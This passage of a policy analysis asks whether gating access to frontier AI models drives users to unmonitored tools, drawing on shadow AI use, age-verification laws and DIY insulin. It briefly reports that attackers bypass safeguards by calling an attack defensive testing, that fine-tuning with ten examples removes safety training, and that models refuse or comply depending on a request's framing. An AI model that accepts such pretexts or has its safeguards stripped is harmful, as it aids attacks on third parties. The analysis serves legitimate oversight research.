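This claim is too strong. More than 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the test is largely a comparison of China with its neighbours. Chinese scientists may differ from South Korean ones in how much they need to publish in English or how quickly they take up new tools. Chinese scientists also never had legal access to ChatGPT, so nobody can make the before-and-after comparison that was possible in Italy. The study makes a good case that a lot of use continued despite the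 block, but it can't show how much use the block prevented.

Most of this was hidden use of the same tool, so the requests still reached OpenAI's servers. But Bao and colleagues describe a market of intermediaries that quickly grew to serve people without legal access. OpenAI can find it hard to tell an intermediary's users apart. If it suspends an account for misuse, it may cut off many harmless people and barely inconvenience the person responsible.

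The situation has also changed since the study's data ended. OpenAI tightened its blocking in July 2024, and Chinese companies now publish some of the best open-weight models. A scientist in Beijing has much less reason to use ChatGPT secretly than in 2023. The same block today would probably lead to less hidden use and more switching to other models.

### Staff who use their own AI accounts

Employers' restrictions affect far more people than vetting programmes do, but the evidence about them is worse. Most of the recent figures come from companies that sell security or data-protection products and benefit from alarming results.

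Log data on employees' AI use are more useful than surveys because they don't depend on what employees admit. Data from the security company Netskope, covering October 2024 to October 2025, show that 47% of employees who used generative AI did so through personal accounts, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026). Verizon's 2026 figure, for employees who used AI on company devices, is 67%, as reported in HCAMag's *Personal AI use at work poses new governance risks for HR*. AI use on those devices had risen from 15% to 45% in a year.

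Logs of company devices and networks miss employees who respond to a ban by using their own phones, which makes the ban look like a success.

Surveys give similar totals. In a January 2026 report by the security company BlackFog, 49% of 2,000 UK and US employees said they used AI tools their employer hadn't approved (Williams, 2026, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*). The market-research company IDC (2025) found that 39% of employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa used free AI tools at work and another 17% used tools they paid for themselves. Some of these people were probably breaking a rule, but others may have worked for employers that had no rule or didn't mind.

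Employees may use personal AI accounts because their employer bans AI tools, or because it offers nothing good. A widely quoted 2025 MIT study found that only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to AI models, while employees at more than 90% regularly used personal tools (reported in Fortune, 2025). At least half of the companies therefore had no official subscription but had staff who used personal tools. At least 30% had both, so buying a subscription didn't always end personal use. The study was small, with interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, and the 90% is a share of companies, not of employees.

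HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees. In it, 41% said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance, and 76% used tools they had found themselves. Even if all of that 41% used their own tools, at least 35% of all respondents did so despite getting some support from their employer. A complete lack of support can therefore explain at most 54% of the people who used their own tools. Many of the others might have done so because the approved tool was poor or because their employer had provided only a page of guidance.

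Convenience probably matters as much as either explanation. Harmonic Security, another vendor, classified 1.9 million minutes of activity on six AI services. TechRadar reports that 64.5% of activity on personal and free accounts was for work, while 45.6% of personal activity was on plans that employers paid for. *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the first figure as the share of the time that employees use personal accounts for work. In either version, people seem to use whichever tool is already open. Someone who plans a holiday on a company account isn't escaping a ban, and the same carelessness may explain much of the work done on personal accounts.

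Evidence about an actual ban is mostly anecdotal. Christian Espinosa, who runs the security company Blue Goat Cyber, told the HR software company Deel about a client that banned ChatGPT for its engineers and monitored them. About six weeks later, Espinosa's team traced design documents to three engineers who were using ChatGPT outside the client's systems. He said the ban had made this use "invisible", and blamed the use on slow approved tools and tight deadlines. The account is believable, but the total number of engineers is unknown, so nearly all of them may have obeyed the ban.

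The lack of a good approved tool is the better-supported explanation, mainly because personal use is so common even in workplaces with no reported ban. But none of these figures compares employees before and after a ban, or similar companies with and without one. A large employer could learn more by introducing a ban in some offices a few months before the others and surveying staff anonymously about what they used.

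Whether personal accounts count as unmonitored depends on the harm. OpenAI or Anthropic can still notice and act if an employee uses one to write malware, but their monitoring is little help if the employee pastes in confidential plans, as many employers fear, because the data have already left the company. Harmonic's data cover six services, all hosted, so they don't measure how many employees run open-weight models on their own machines.

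### Age checks that only some websites apply

Since January 2023, Louisiana and more than 20 other US states have required websites with substantial adult content to check visitors' ages. Adults can pass these checks but must first prove a personal detail, much as users do when an AI company checks their identity.

The two largest adult sites in the United States responded differently to the age-check laws. Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana, where the state's system could confirm that a visitor was over 18 without identifying them. In nearly all the states that followed, the checks were more intrusive, and Pornhub withdrew from those states. Its main rival, based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

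In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) used Google searches to estimate how people responded to age-verification laws. They compared searches in states that adopted a law with a "synthetic control", an estimate of what searches there would have been without the law, based on data from states that had none. They published their hypotheses and method in advance, and the results held up when they repeated the analysis with many other reasonable choices of data and method.

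The table gives the estimates from the preprint *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025). Each estimate is the sum of weekly differences, measured in points, and 100 points equal one week of searches at a term's peak.

| Search | Points after one month | Points after three months | Percentage change over three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −139.7 | −439.9 | −51% |
| The rival that ignored the laws | +137.0 | +362.1 | +48.1% |
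| VPN | +94.8 | +173.3 | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +30.0 | +45.3 | +4.3% |

Google scales each term to its own peak, so a point for one site may represent far more searches than a point for the other. The ratio of 362 to 440, or 82%, therefore doesn't show what share of the lost searches moved to the rival. If, hypothetically, Pornhub normally received 10 million visits in these states and the rival 4 million, Pornhub would lose 5.1 million and the rival would gain 1.9 million, or 38% of the loss. If both sites had started with 10 million, the figure would be 94%.

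For the same reason, the data can't support the researchers' suggestion that the laws probably reduced overall consumption. Pornhub's loss may well have been larger than the rival's gain, but there are many smaller sites, and general searches for porn went up slightly.

More than half of the extra VPN searches came in the first month, which resembles the quick rise and fall in Italy. If Google's data place successful VPN users in another state, they drop out of their home state's figures even though they still visit Pornhub. The main estimate, a 51% fall in searches, therefore probably overstates how many people stopped using the site. These VPN users are hidden users of the same site, unlike the people who switched to its rival.

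Because Pornhub withdrew from most of the states, the averages mainly measure the effect of a closure. Louisiana is a better test of an identity check, and Lang and colleagues found broadly similar effects there, although it is only one state. If that is right, a check that protected people's anonymity drove away about as many of them as a complete withdrawal did. Users could easily switch to a free and very similar site, so even a small inconvenience may have been enough. Texas provides some evidence that access caused the change. A court challenge delayed the law there, and searches for Pornhub fell sharply only after the law took effect and the site withdrew.

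The laws exist to protect children, but search data can't separate children from adults. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, argues that minors are especially good at using VPNs, so the laws may restrict adults more than children. That is plausible, but the center's analysis also relies on Google searches, so it can't separate the two groups either.

An AI company that introduces an identity check when its competitors don't should expect some users to leave for a provider without one. Most of them would probably still use a hosted service that somebody could monitor. Fewer would probably leave if they use AI for difficult work, where models differ in quality and switching can have drawbacks. For simple tasks that dozens of models can do, the response to age checks on adult websites may be a fairly good guide to how many users would leave.

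Data on individuals would help more than another study of searches. *Age-verification laws and adult websites* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses records of individual internet activity to measure how the laws change the time people spend on adult sites. Similar records could show what share of the people who left a site with age checks went to one without them, the age-check equivalent of the diversion share.

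## Where the insulin comparison holds and where it fails

Like people who built their own insulin loops, defenders who turned to GLM-5.2 after a refusal had a legitimate purpose, wanted something the approved product didn't give them, and had the skill to get it elsewhere. But the two cases differ on several of the conditions that determine whether a gate backfires.

| Condition | Home-built insulin systems | AI models | Does the comparison hold? |
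|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of need | Lifelong, with dozens of risky decisions a day | Urgent for a company under attack, milder for most users | In emergencies |
| Quality of the alternative | About as good as approved systems, and at first there were none | About five months behind the frontier, but sometimes better for tasks that hosted models refuse | Partly |
| Skill and cost of switching | A pump, a sensor and months of learning | One line of code for another hosted model, very expensive servers to self-host near the frontier | For self-hosting |
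| Reason for leaving | Mostly no suitable product available | Refusals, price, privacy and fear of losing access | Partly |
| Who bears the harm | The user or the user's child | Often strangers | No |
| Malicious users | Few, if any | A dangerous minority | No |
| Shared safety data | Users' data supported studies and an FDA application | Scattered incident reports | Barely |
| Return to oversight | Clinics supported users, and a version of Loop won clearance | Users can come back, but nobody can recall a downloaded model | For honest users |

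The reasons for leaving differ more than the table suggests. Patients waited for automated insulin delivery because the FDA was checking that the devices worked, not because it objected to people with diabetes using them. An AI gate is often meant to keep some people out permanently. Faster approval would help a refused defender much as it would have helped a patient, but it can't solve the whole problem when some applicants should never be approved.

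The diabetes community's sharing of safety data would also be hard to copy for AI. Loop users could send researchers their glucose readings, which measure benefit and harm on the same scale for everyone. There is no comparable measure for AI misuse, and people who use AI to build ransomware are unlikely to report their results.

### Whose risk it is

A person who builds an insulin loop for themselves risks their own health. Parents who build one for a child put the child at risk, which is harder to justify, but they care deeply about the result. Both therefore have good reason to test the system carefully and tell others about faults.

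AI misuse benefits the person doing it and harms someone else. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how, in 2025, a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations by telling it the work was defensive testing. The victims hadn't agreed to any risk, and a more careful attacker would have done them more harm.

Monitoring therefore serves a different purpose in each case. A clinician reads a patient's glucose data to protect the patient, who has a reason to share them. An AI provider checks requests for signs of an attack to protect other people from the user, and an attacker has good reason to hide. Doctors could support DIY users without endorsing their systems because both wanted the same thing. That approach could work for AI users with honest purposes, such as Hugging Face, which was investigating an attack on itself, but it can't work for the attackers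 a gate also turns away.

The size of the worst case also matters. Very few people with type 1 diabetes built a loop, but an equally small share of AI users could do great damage if it included one capable attacker.

### What stayed under supervision

Most home-built loops replaced only the software. The pump and sensor were largely products a regulator had already approved, and their makers still had to report serious faults. The FDA could then create a category for the missing software and let somebody apply for authorization under it.

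A self-hosted model replaces the monitored product entirely. The original provider supplies no part of the new system, so it can't see a fault, warn the user or withdraw a component. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the developer of an open-weight model also can't trace a particular misuse back to its source, so harm is harder both to prevent and to remedy. Manufacturers could limit DIY insulin use by discontinuing a compatible pump, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

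Hardware provides some control, since most people can run only smaller, weaker models at home. The risk framework concludes that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. These barriers offer some protection against amateurs but very little against governments or organised criminals.

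Gomes wants to use this dependence on hardware for oversight. Future AI chips would record large training runs, check in regularly with a licensing authority and allow the most capable models to run only on approved machines. The chips would then be much like the approved insulin pump, a supervised part that even an unapproved system needs. But Gomes accepts that existing chips would keep working without these checks for years, and that governments could use such controls to suppress legitimate research or favour particular companies.

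### The argument that restriction displaces risk

Gomes also gives the fullest published version of the displacement argument. It comes down to four premises:

1. Most countries and organisations can't train or host a frontier model, so they depend on a few providers in a few countries.
2. If access is severely restricted and nothing governed replaces it, demand moves to unofficial tools, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation.
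3. Oversight is weaker in those places than in the ones users left.
4. Restriction leaves the underlying danger in place, because people can cheaply remove a model's safety training whether or not its weights are public.

If all four are true, restriction makes risk harder to see without reducing it much. Gomes says only that displacement "may" offset the gain from containment, and accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

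The paper is mainly about restrictions on open-weight models, whereas most of the 2026 gates applied to hosted ones. People who can't get access to a hosted model turn to open-weight models. A government that restricted both would leave them fewer alternatives, so evidence about one kind of restriction doesn't automatically apply to the other.

The first premise is well supported. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI needs. But this better explains why a government might worry about dependence than what an engineer does after a refusal.

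The argument depends most on its second premise, which has the weakest support. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. An organisation counts towards that figure even if only one employee broke the rules, and the public tools people use at work are mostly hosted services whose providers can see the requests. Gomes also notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, which shows that alternatives exist but not that anyone turned to them because of an access gate.

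Some evidence also counts against the argument. When ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy, Bonabi's team found that developers' output fell, with no sign of substantial switching to Copilot. When Fable became unavailable, much of its business probably moved to Anthropic's other models. Gomes might reply that these users had governed alternatives, and that the argument applies only to users who don't. That is fair for Fable, but it also means that the argument doesn't apply to most commercial gates, because a user refused by one American provider can usually try another.

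The third premise is only partly right. A foreign host can still monitor its users, but the Firefox experiment suggests that some hosts don't act on what they could see.

For the fourth, Gomes relies on an experiment showing that closed models had this weakness too. Researchers compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own retraining service, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI ran the retraining and could inspect the examples or close the account, which nobody can do on a private machine. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), which opposes restrictions on open models, concedes that closed ones have this advantage.

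Some of the critics' other arguments against the 2026 restrictions don't depend on users moving to unmonitored tools. Saxe thinks gates mostly hold back defenders, because attackers already avoid monitored models. Defenders also outnumber attackers and have far more computing power, so Saxe wants companies to give them wide access under monitoring. Saxe adds that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years without transforming their operations. If AI has helped attackers so little, the case for gates is weaker, but so is the worry about pushing users to unmonitored tools, because that would do little damage.

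*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that policymakers should regulate the services that provide access to models rather than the models themselves. A provider can see new accounts, payments and patterns of queries long before a regulator can. Stout's example is Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had harvested more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The argument is a good one against banning downloads, but it also supports identity checks, because a provider can hardly keep out fraudulent accounts without checking who opens them.

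The most worrying form of displacement is slower. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares frontier AI to satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years and kept the power to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. The paper concludes that "coercion invites exit." Paul Triolo, a consultant, similarly told Gordon in June that companies and governments would explore non-American models until Washington made its criteria clear.

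The insulin comparison holds rather well in one respect, which is that a gate can create an alternative for many people by frustrating a few. Lewis and a few programmers built an insulin system that thousands of people later copied. A study of who switches in the month after a restriction would miss this effect. But the June order can't have led Z.ai to build GLM-5.2, which it released the next day. Chinese companies had their own commercial reasons to publish models, and would probably have kept doing so even if Fable had never been withdrawn.

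### The case for gates

The simplest reply to the displacement argument is that most people don't switch to unmonitored tools. None of the AI cases shows a mass move to self-hosting, and the insulin movement stayed small even though its members needed an alternative far more than most AI users do. This reading is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because no AI study has counted the people who moved to private machines.

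Another reply is that a delay can be useful even if the gate eventually fails. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), the best evidence so far, compares 13 large American organisations that got early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that couldn't get it. The organisations with access more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

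Attackers don't seem to have benefited from the extra disclosures. The share of flaws that they exploited within a month fell from 1.4% to 0.5% because more flaws were disclosed, while the number exploited didn't change. For example, 14 exploited flaws would be 1.4% of 1,000 disclosed flaws but only 0.5% of 2,800. Mosk's result is still encouraging, since publishing more flaws could easily have led to more attacks.

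A larger limitation is that the comparison covers only what happened when some defenders got Mythos. Early access clearly helped them find flaws. But to evaluate a gate, we need to know whether keeping Mythos from everyone else prevented attacks, and the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had got it. The comparison firms also work under different disclosure rules.

Mosk also followed independent researchers, who sell the flaws they find and had no access to Mythos. Those who had worked only on the favoured organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were just as likely to stay active. Mosk doesn't record which AI tools they used, so some may have turned to open-weight models, but the visible response was to look for bugs elsewhere. People shut out of a tool sometimes change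 what they work on and keep their old tools, a possibility the displacement argument leaves out.

The delay a gate provides has shrunk since 2025, when AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on cybersecurity. It also matters who can use that time. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a fully closed model makes the defensive benefit narrow and dependent on the vendor's private choices.

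A gate aimed at attackers can also succeed even if it drives away some defenders, but only if attackers want the hosted model and have no equally good substitute. Saxe doubts that they want it, but a fair amount of evidence suggests that many do. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) analyzes 160 threads on cybercrime forums. Members mostly tried to use mainstream AI tools or get past their safeguards, and had very little success with custom-made criminal ones. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service sold as an independent model, relied partly on commercial models.

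Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These operations used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and apart from one case of illicit copying, none involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. This is the expected result if the stricter gates worked, but Fable was on sale for only about two of those nine months, and the company can report only the misuse it detects.

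*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), however, found open-weight models with their safeguards removed in hundreds of malicious applications, including some that generate malicious code. Attackers evidently use both kinds of model, so Saxe's claim is too strong as a description of attackers in general, though it may be true of the most skilled.

The same evidence complicates the case for strict gates. Anthropic could disrupt these operations because they ran on Claude. If an access check had turned away the espionage group in 2025, it would have denied the group a useful tool, but Anthropic would have learned nothing about the group's methods and had nothing to share with the authorities. Whether turning the group away would have been better depends on how good its next-best tool was.

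Some of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. AI Frontiers argues that nobody should restrict a general-purpose technology without confident evidence of serious harm. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reply in *Beyond the Binary* that waiting for such evidence could be a serious mistake because nobody can recall a published model. They have the better argument about publishing weights, but a weaker one about gates on hosted models, which a company can loosen or tighten in a day. Those who predict displacement don't have confident evidence either, so anyone who asks for it from supporters of restriction should ask for it from them too.

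### People who switch in public

Nearly everything known about switching comes from people who were happy to talk about it. Lewis gave interviews, Hugging Face published a disclosure, and Ng wrote about the code review in a newsletter. They were all skilled, had honest purposes, and wanted others to learn from what they did.

This bias is tolerable for insulin. Someone who quietly runs a loop at home probably wants the same thing as someone who posts about it, although the quiet user may be less skilled and have more accidents. In AI, a user who switches quietly could be a hospital that doesn't want to publicise a break-in, or the person who broke in. We could collect many more cases like Hugging Face's and learn nothing about how many attackers switch.

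The research on criminals doesn't fill the gap. Anthropic's report includes only people who used Claude and got caught. Forum studies include only people who discuss their methods where researchers can read them, and the most capable attackers are probably more discreet. A count of malicious applications doesn't show whether their makers had first tried a hosted model and failed. An attacker who lost a Claude account and now runs GLM-5.3 on a private server could easily be missing from all these sources.

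AI companies might be able to find some of these people. Anthropic already shares intelligence with the authorities and other companies about the groups it bans. If investigators later caught one of those groups in a new attack, they could look for signs of which model it had switched to. A few dozen such cases would be a biased sample, since only careless groups get caught twice, but they would at least be evidence about attackers.

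## Access and monitoring designs that keep users in view

AI companies can do little about an attacker who moves to a private machine, but they have more influence over honest users such as Hugging Face. Refusals, slow applications for access and worries about confidential data need different remedies, however, and attackers can exploit most of those remedies.

### Published criteria, deadlines and appeals

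A security team that doesn't know what an access gate requires, or when it will get an answer, has good reason to look for another tool. A company could remove that reason by publishing its criteria, promising a decision by a fixed date and having a second person review rejections. Anthropic already has a target response time, but OpenAI doesn't.

Developers face the same uncertainty when a government decides which models they may release. ARI (2026), an AI policy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases "based on unspecified criteria". ARI accepts that governments sometimes have to stop a release, but wants them to follow a clearly defined procedure.

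A deadline needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer misses it. Under OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, a developer could release its model if the government's evaluators hadn't finished in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that such a gate binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A developer could exploit this by submitting a model when the agency is busiest. Automatically approving late applications from individual users would be riskier still, because attackers could flood the queue until some applications went through unread. Late applications should go to a senior reviewer instead.

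Published criteria also help attackers write convincing applications. A company can limit this by publishing what applicants must prove and keeping its methods for spotting forgeries secret. The main drawback is the time reviewers spend, though clear criteria should discourage some hopeless applications.

### Access in an emergency

Security teams that enrol before an attack avoid the worst delays. AI companies could enrol many of them at once through insurers or national cybersecurity agencies, which already know who does this work. But every approved account is worth stealing, and the owner of an account that sits unused for months may not notice the theft.

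Early enrolment will always miss someone. For example, a five-person incident-response firm might get a call at nine on a Friday night from a client with an intruder in its network. The firm needs to analyse the client's logs that night but isn't enrolled with any AI company.

| | Plain refusal | Ordinary application | Temporary logged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a frontier model starts to help | Never | Monday at the earliest, possibly 11 days later | Within about two hours |
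| What the firm uses tonight | Manual work or an open-weight model | Manual work or an open-weight model | The frontier model |
| Who can see tonight's AI work | Perhaps a hosting company | Perhaps a hosting company | The AI company |
| Main danger | The client's passwords reach an unfamiliar host | Approval comes after the damage | An impostor gets in |

After a plain refusal, the firm can't easily do what Hugging Face did, because it has no servers that could run GLM-5.2. It could rent some, but setting them up might take much of the night. The quickest choice is to send the log to a company that hosts an open-weight model, but that could expose the client's passwords to a host nobody has checked.

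If the firm applies to OpenAI, it may first need a physical security key, which nobody on its staff owns. Some applicants have reported approval within one business day, which here would mean Monday. Anthropic's target is seven business days, which would end 11 days after the call, and the firm would need a second approval to work on a client's systems. With either company, the firm would spend the weekend using the same tools it would have used if it had been refused.

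To grant temporary access, an on-call reviewer checks the firm's registration, speaks to a named employee by video, and phones the client on a number from public records, since the intruder may control the client's email. The firm then gets one account for 72 hours. The model will read and explain the log, but it won't write attack code or connect to any network. The AI company records everything and reviews it before access expires.

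OpenAI came close to this in July when it admitted Hugging Face within a day, though it already knew the attack was real. A standing service would cost more because someone has to be on call for all 168 hours of the week, which takes at least five people working 40 hours each. AI companies could share one team.

Impostors are the main danger. Suppose a company gets 100 emergency requests, 95 genuine and five from attackers, and its checks catch three of the five attackers. If fast access saves each genuine victim an average of $20,000, the total benefit is $1.9 million. The scheme is worthwhile unless the two remaining attackers each do over $950,000 more damage than they could have done with other tools. That much damage seems unlikely with a three-day account limited to reading logs, although an intruder could use it to sort through stolen data.

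### Tiers by the risk of the task

A single refusal rule treats everything that looks like hacking alike, and models can apply it inconsistently. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests for the same actions, including copying files likely to contain passwords and deleting activity records. Three frontier models refused one request and carried out the other because the two had different introductions.

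Linder and colleagues propose that companies ignore the stated motive and judge a request on five points:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much it would help defenders
- how often legitimate users ask for it

Security experts developed these points by labelling prompts and looking for pairs that seemed similar but deserved different treatment. The framework doesn't specify where a company should draw the line. The table applies three of the points to the invented firm's log, using illustrative ratings.

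| Request | Share of an attack | Help to defenders | Legitimate demand | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the events in order | Almost none | High | Common | Allow for everyone |
| List the stolen passwords that worked | Small | High | Common after a break-in | Allow for verified or temporary users |
| Write code that repeats the break-in | Large | Moderate, to test a repair | Less common | Allow for approved teams |
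| Run that code against other companies | Nearly all | None | Very rare | Refuse everyone |

Under such a rule, defenders would be less likely to leave over false refusals. The rule could also be stricter than today's filters in some cases, since a harmless-sounding introduction would no longer help an attacker. OpenAI already does part of this by relaxing its filters more readily for routine security work than for advanced work.

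The design is expensive because experts have to label many examples and keep them current. Attackers can also split an operation into requests that each look minor, a weakness that Linder and colleagues acknowledge. A company can catch this only by looking at many requests together, so it has to keep records, which users with confidential data want to avoid.

### Records that protect confidential data

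One compromise is for customers to keep the full prompts and answers in storage they control, while the AI company keeps only a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone altered it. Automatic filters would still scan requests as they arrived. If a filter flagged a request, an auditor could ask for the relevant entries and compare them with the fingerprints.

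A dishonest customer could delete the entries. The fingerprints would reveal the deletion but not what the entries contained, so the contract should let the AI company end access when records are missing. The company would also find it harder to notice an attacker who spreads an operation over several accounts.

Audits could also be misused, for example to look at a competitor's code. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, offers one possible safeguard. It would let AI developers require their auditors to inspect documents on site and restrict what the auditors copy or write down. AI companies could offer their customers the same protection.

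Anthropic's plan for customer-controlled storage may soon test a version of this. It won't attract users whose data must stay on site, because the AI company's servers still have to process each request.

### Vetted hosts for open-weight models

Some people will prefer an open-weight model however good the closed alternatives become. A vetted host would run the model for them, check who they are, keep records and act on misuse. Users would avoid the original developer's refusals, but the host could still see how they use the model.

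Özcan and colleagues report that the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after a model's release, and encourages developers to focus on earlier safeguards and clear documentation. A host is one of the few parties that can still monitor use after release.

The security review in Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 is the closest thing to a trial, but it exempts smaller hosts, and licences are hard to enforce. Meta banned military use in its licence, but according to Özcan and colleagues, the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models anyway.

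Reviewing hosts' documents wouldn't be enough either, since no host stopped Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. Whoever vets the hosts should also pay testers to act like attackers and check whether the hosts react.

Vetting would raise the host's prices, and attackers could choose a cheaper host that doesn't scrutinize its users. Large hosts might also lobby for requirements that small competitors can't afford. People could mistake a badge for approval of every model on the service, so the vetting body should make clear that it approves only the monitoring.

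### Incident reports about any tool

Better reporting may reveal harm after users leave a monitored tool, though it gives them no reason to stay. Current rules depend mostly on developers, who can't see private copies of their models. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

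An AI version of MedWatch, the FDA's adverse-event reporting programme, would take reports about any model from victims, users and employees, without asking whether they had permission to use it. People who broke a rule may need legal protection before they come forward. The agency running it would also have to filter out mistaken reports and malicious ones about competitors.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, members of the public could report critical safety incidents confidentially to a new Commerce Department official. The official would have to review every report from a developer, but could choose whether to review one from the public.

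The bill's definitions would exclude most of the harm that a displaced user might cause. An attack counts as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If an attacker used a self-hosted model to do $10 million of damage to a hospital, the damage would be far below that threshold. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which would exclude capable models trained with fewer.

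### The three federal proposals

By early December 2026, three proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress or in draft. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. The SAFE AI Act appeared as a discussion draft on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to announcements carried by Targeted News Service.

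All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They differ in what a developer must do first.

| Proposal | What the developer needs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In the July text, registration for large developers but no approval of each model | Licensed independent organisations |
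| MONITOR Act | Approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Tests before internal use or release, and compliance with government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company |

These gates apply to developers and their models. In their comparison, Hashim and colleagues mention no deadline for approving a model, no right of access for outside researchers and no tracking of users who move elsewhere, though a short news article could easily omit such details.

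The July FRONTIER text doesn't require approval for models, so it needs no approval deadline. It does limit emergency orders, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The government would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

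These rules might have made little difference in June. The government lifted its controls on Fable and Mythos after 18 days, within the 45-day limit. The rules would have given Anthropic a formal way to contest the export-control order. But they cover only restrictions based on an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department could have argued that its order rested on other grounds.

The July text removes one obstacle for researchers by exempting a developer that shares a model mainly for evaluation from publishing the report required for an ordinary release. But only auditors get a right to inspect, so outside researchers still depend on the company's goodwill. The report for an ordinary release must list the general restrictions on the model's use, which would show what kinds of people a company excludes but not how many it turned away or where they went.

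The MONITOR Act would make deadlines far more important. Suppose approval takes two months, and open-weight models match a closed model five months after its developer finishes it. Ordinary customers would then have the better model for only three months before a free equivalent appeared. The lag might lengthen if open-weight developers also learn from the closed model's answers, since they too would have to wait for its release. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. Such monitors could help the government see what developers are doing, but not what users do after switching to models on their own machines.

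The SAFE AI draft is the strictest of the three, and Hashim and colleagues see its timetable as its biggest problem. The government could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If open models stay five months behind closed ones, by then people will be able to download models as good as the closed ones released 13 months after the law passes. The sponsors promise due process and an emergency power limited to serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That would improve on the June order if the final text includes firm time limits.

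Any of the bills could cover use that moves to unmonitored tools with fairly small changes. Congress could require companies to publish how many users they turn away, and could lower the threshold for reports from the public.

### What to measure

AI companies should start by reviewing refusals of verified users, which are more likely to be mistakes because these users have already passed the checks. They should count refused tasks rather than individual refusals, because one person may try the same thing 20 times. The count should include cases where a weaker model answered instead. People should check a sample, since the keyword search used by Campbell and colleagues overcounted refusals. Companies could also send the same request with different introductions and record how often the decision changes.

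Abandoned applications are almost as easy to count. A company can see whether applicants stop at the identity document, the security key or the request for data retention, and each problem needs a different fix. It should also count the users who were refused, saw the offer to apply and never started an application.

Finding out where rejected applicants go is harder. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 of them six months later and 400 reply, of whom 72 (18%) now run a model privately for the work the company refused. The true share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 7.2%, if none of the other 600 do so, to 67.2%, if all of them do. A precise estimate would need a much higher response rate, which an independent researcher who promised anonymity would probably get.

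Even 18% would overstate the share of rejected applicants whom the rejection pushed to a private model, because some would have chosen one anyway. If 11% of similar approved applicants also run one, the rejection accounts for about seven percentage points. The fairest comparison would come from a programme with more qualified applicants than places, where the company could choose among them by lottery and then follow both those admitted and those turned away.

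Attackers won't answer a survey, so investigators would have to record which model each attacker used and whether another provider had already banned them. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill announced by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) in July, would let developers share more information about security threats, which could help them track a banned group across services. But if companies also shared the names of rejected applicants, one mistaken rejection could shut an honest researcher out of every monitored service.

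## Safe harbours for research and reporting

People who have moved to an unmonitored tool have little reason to tell anyone when something goes wrong, particularly if they could lose an account or a job by reporting it. A safe harbour is a promise to protect people from stated penalties if they meet stated conditions, but it doesn't make everything they do legal. For example, a company may promise not to sue researchers who attack its chatbot to find flaws, but a researcher who uses those flaws to steal from customers can still go to prison.

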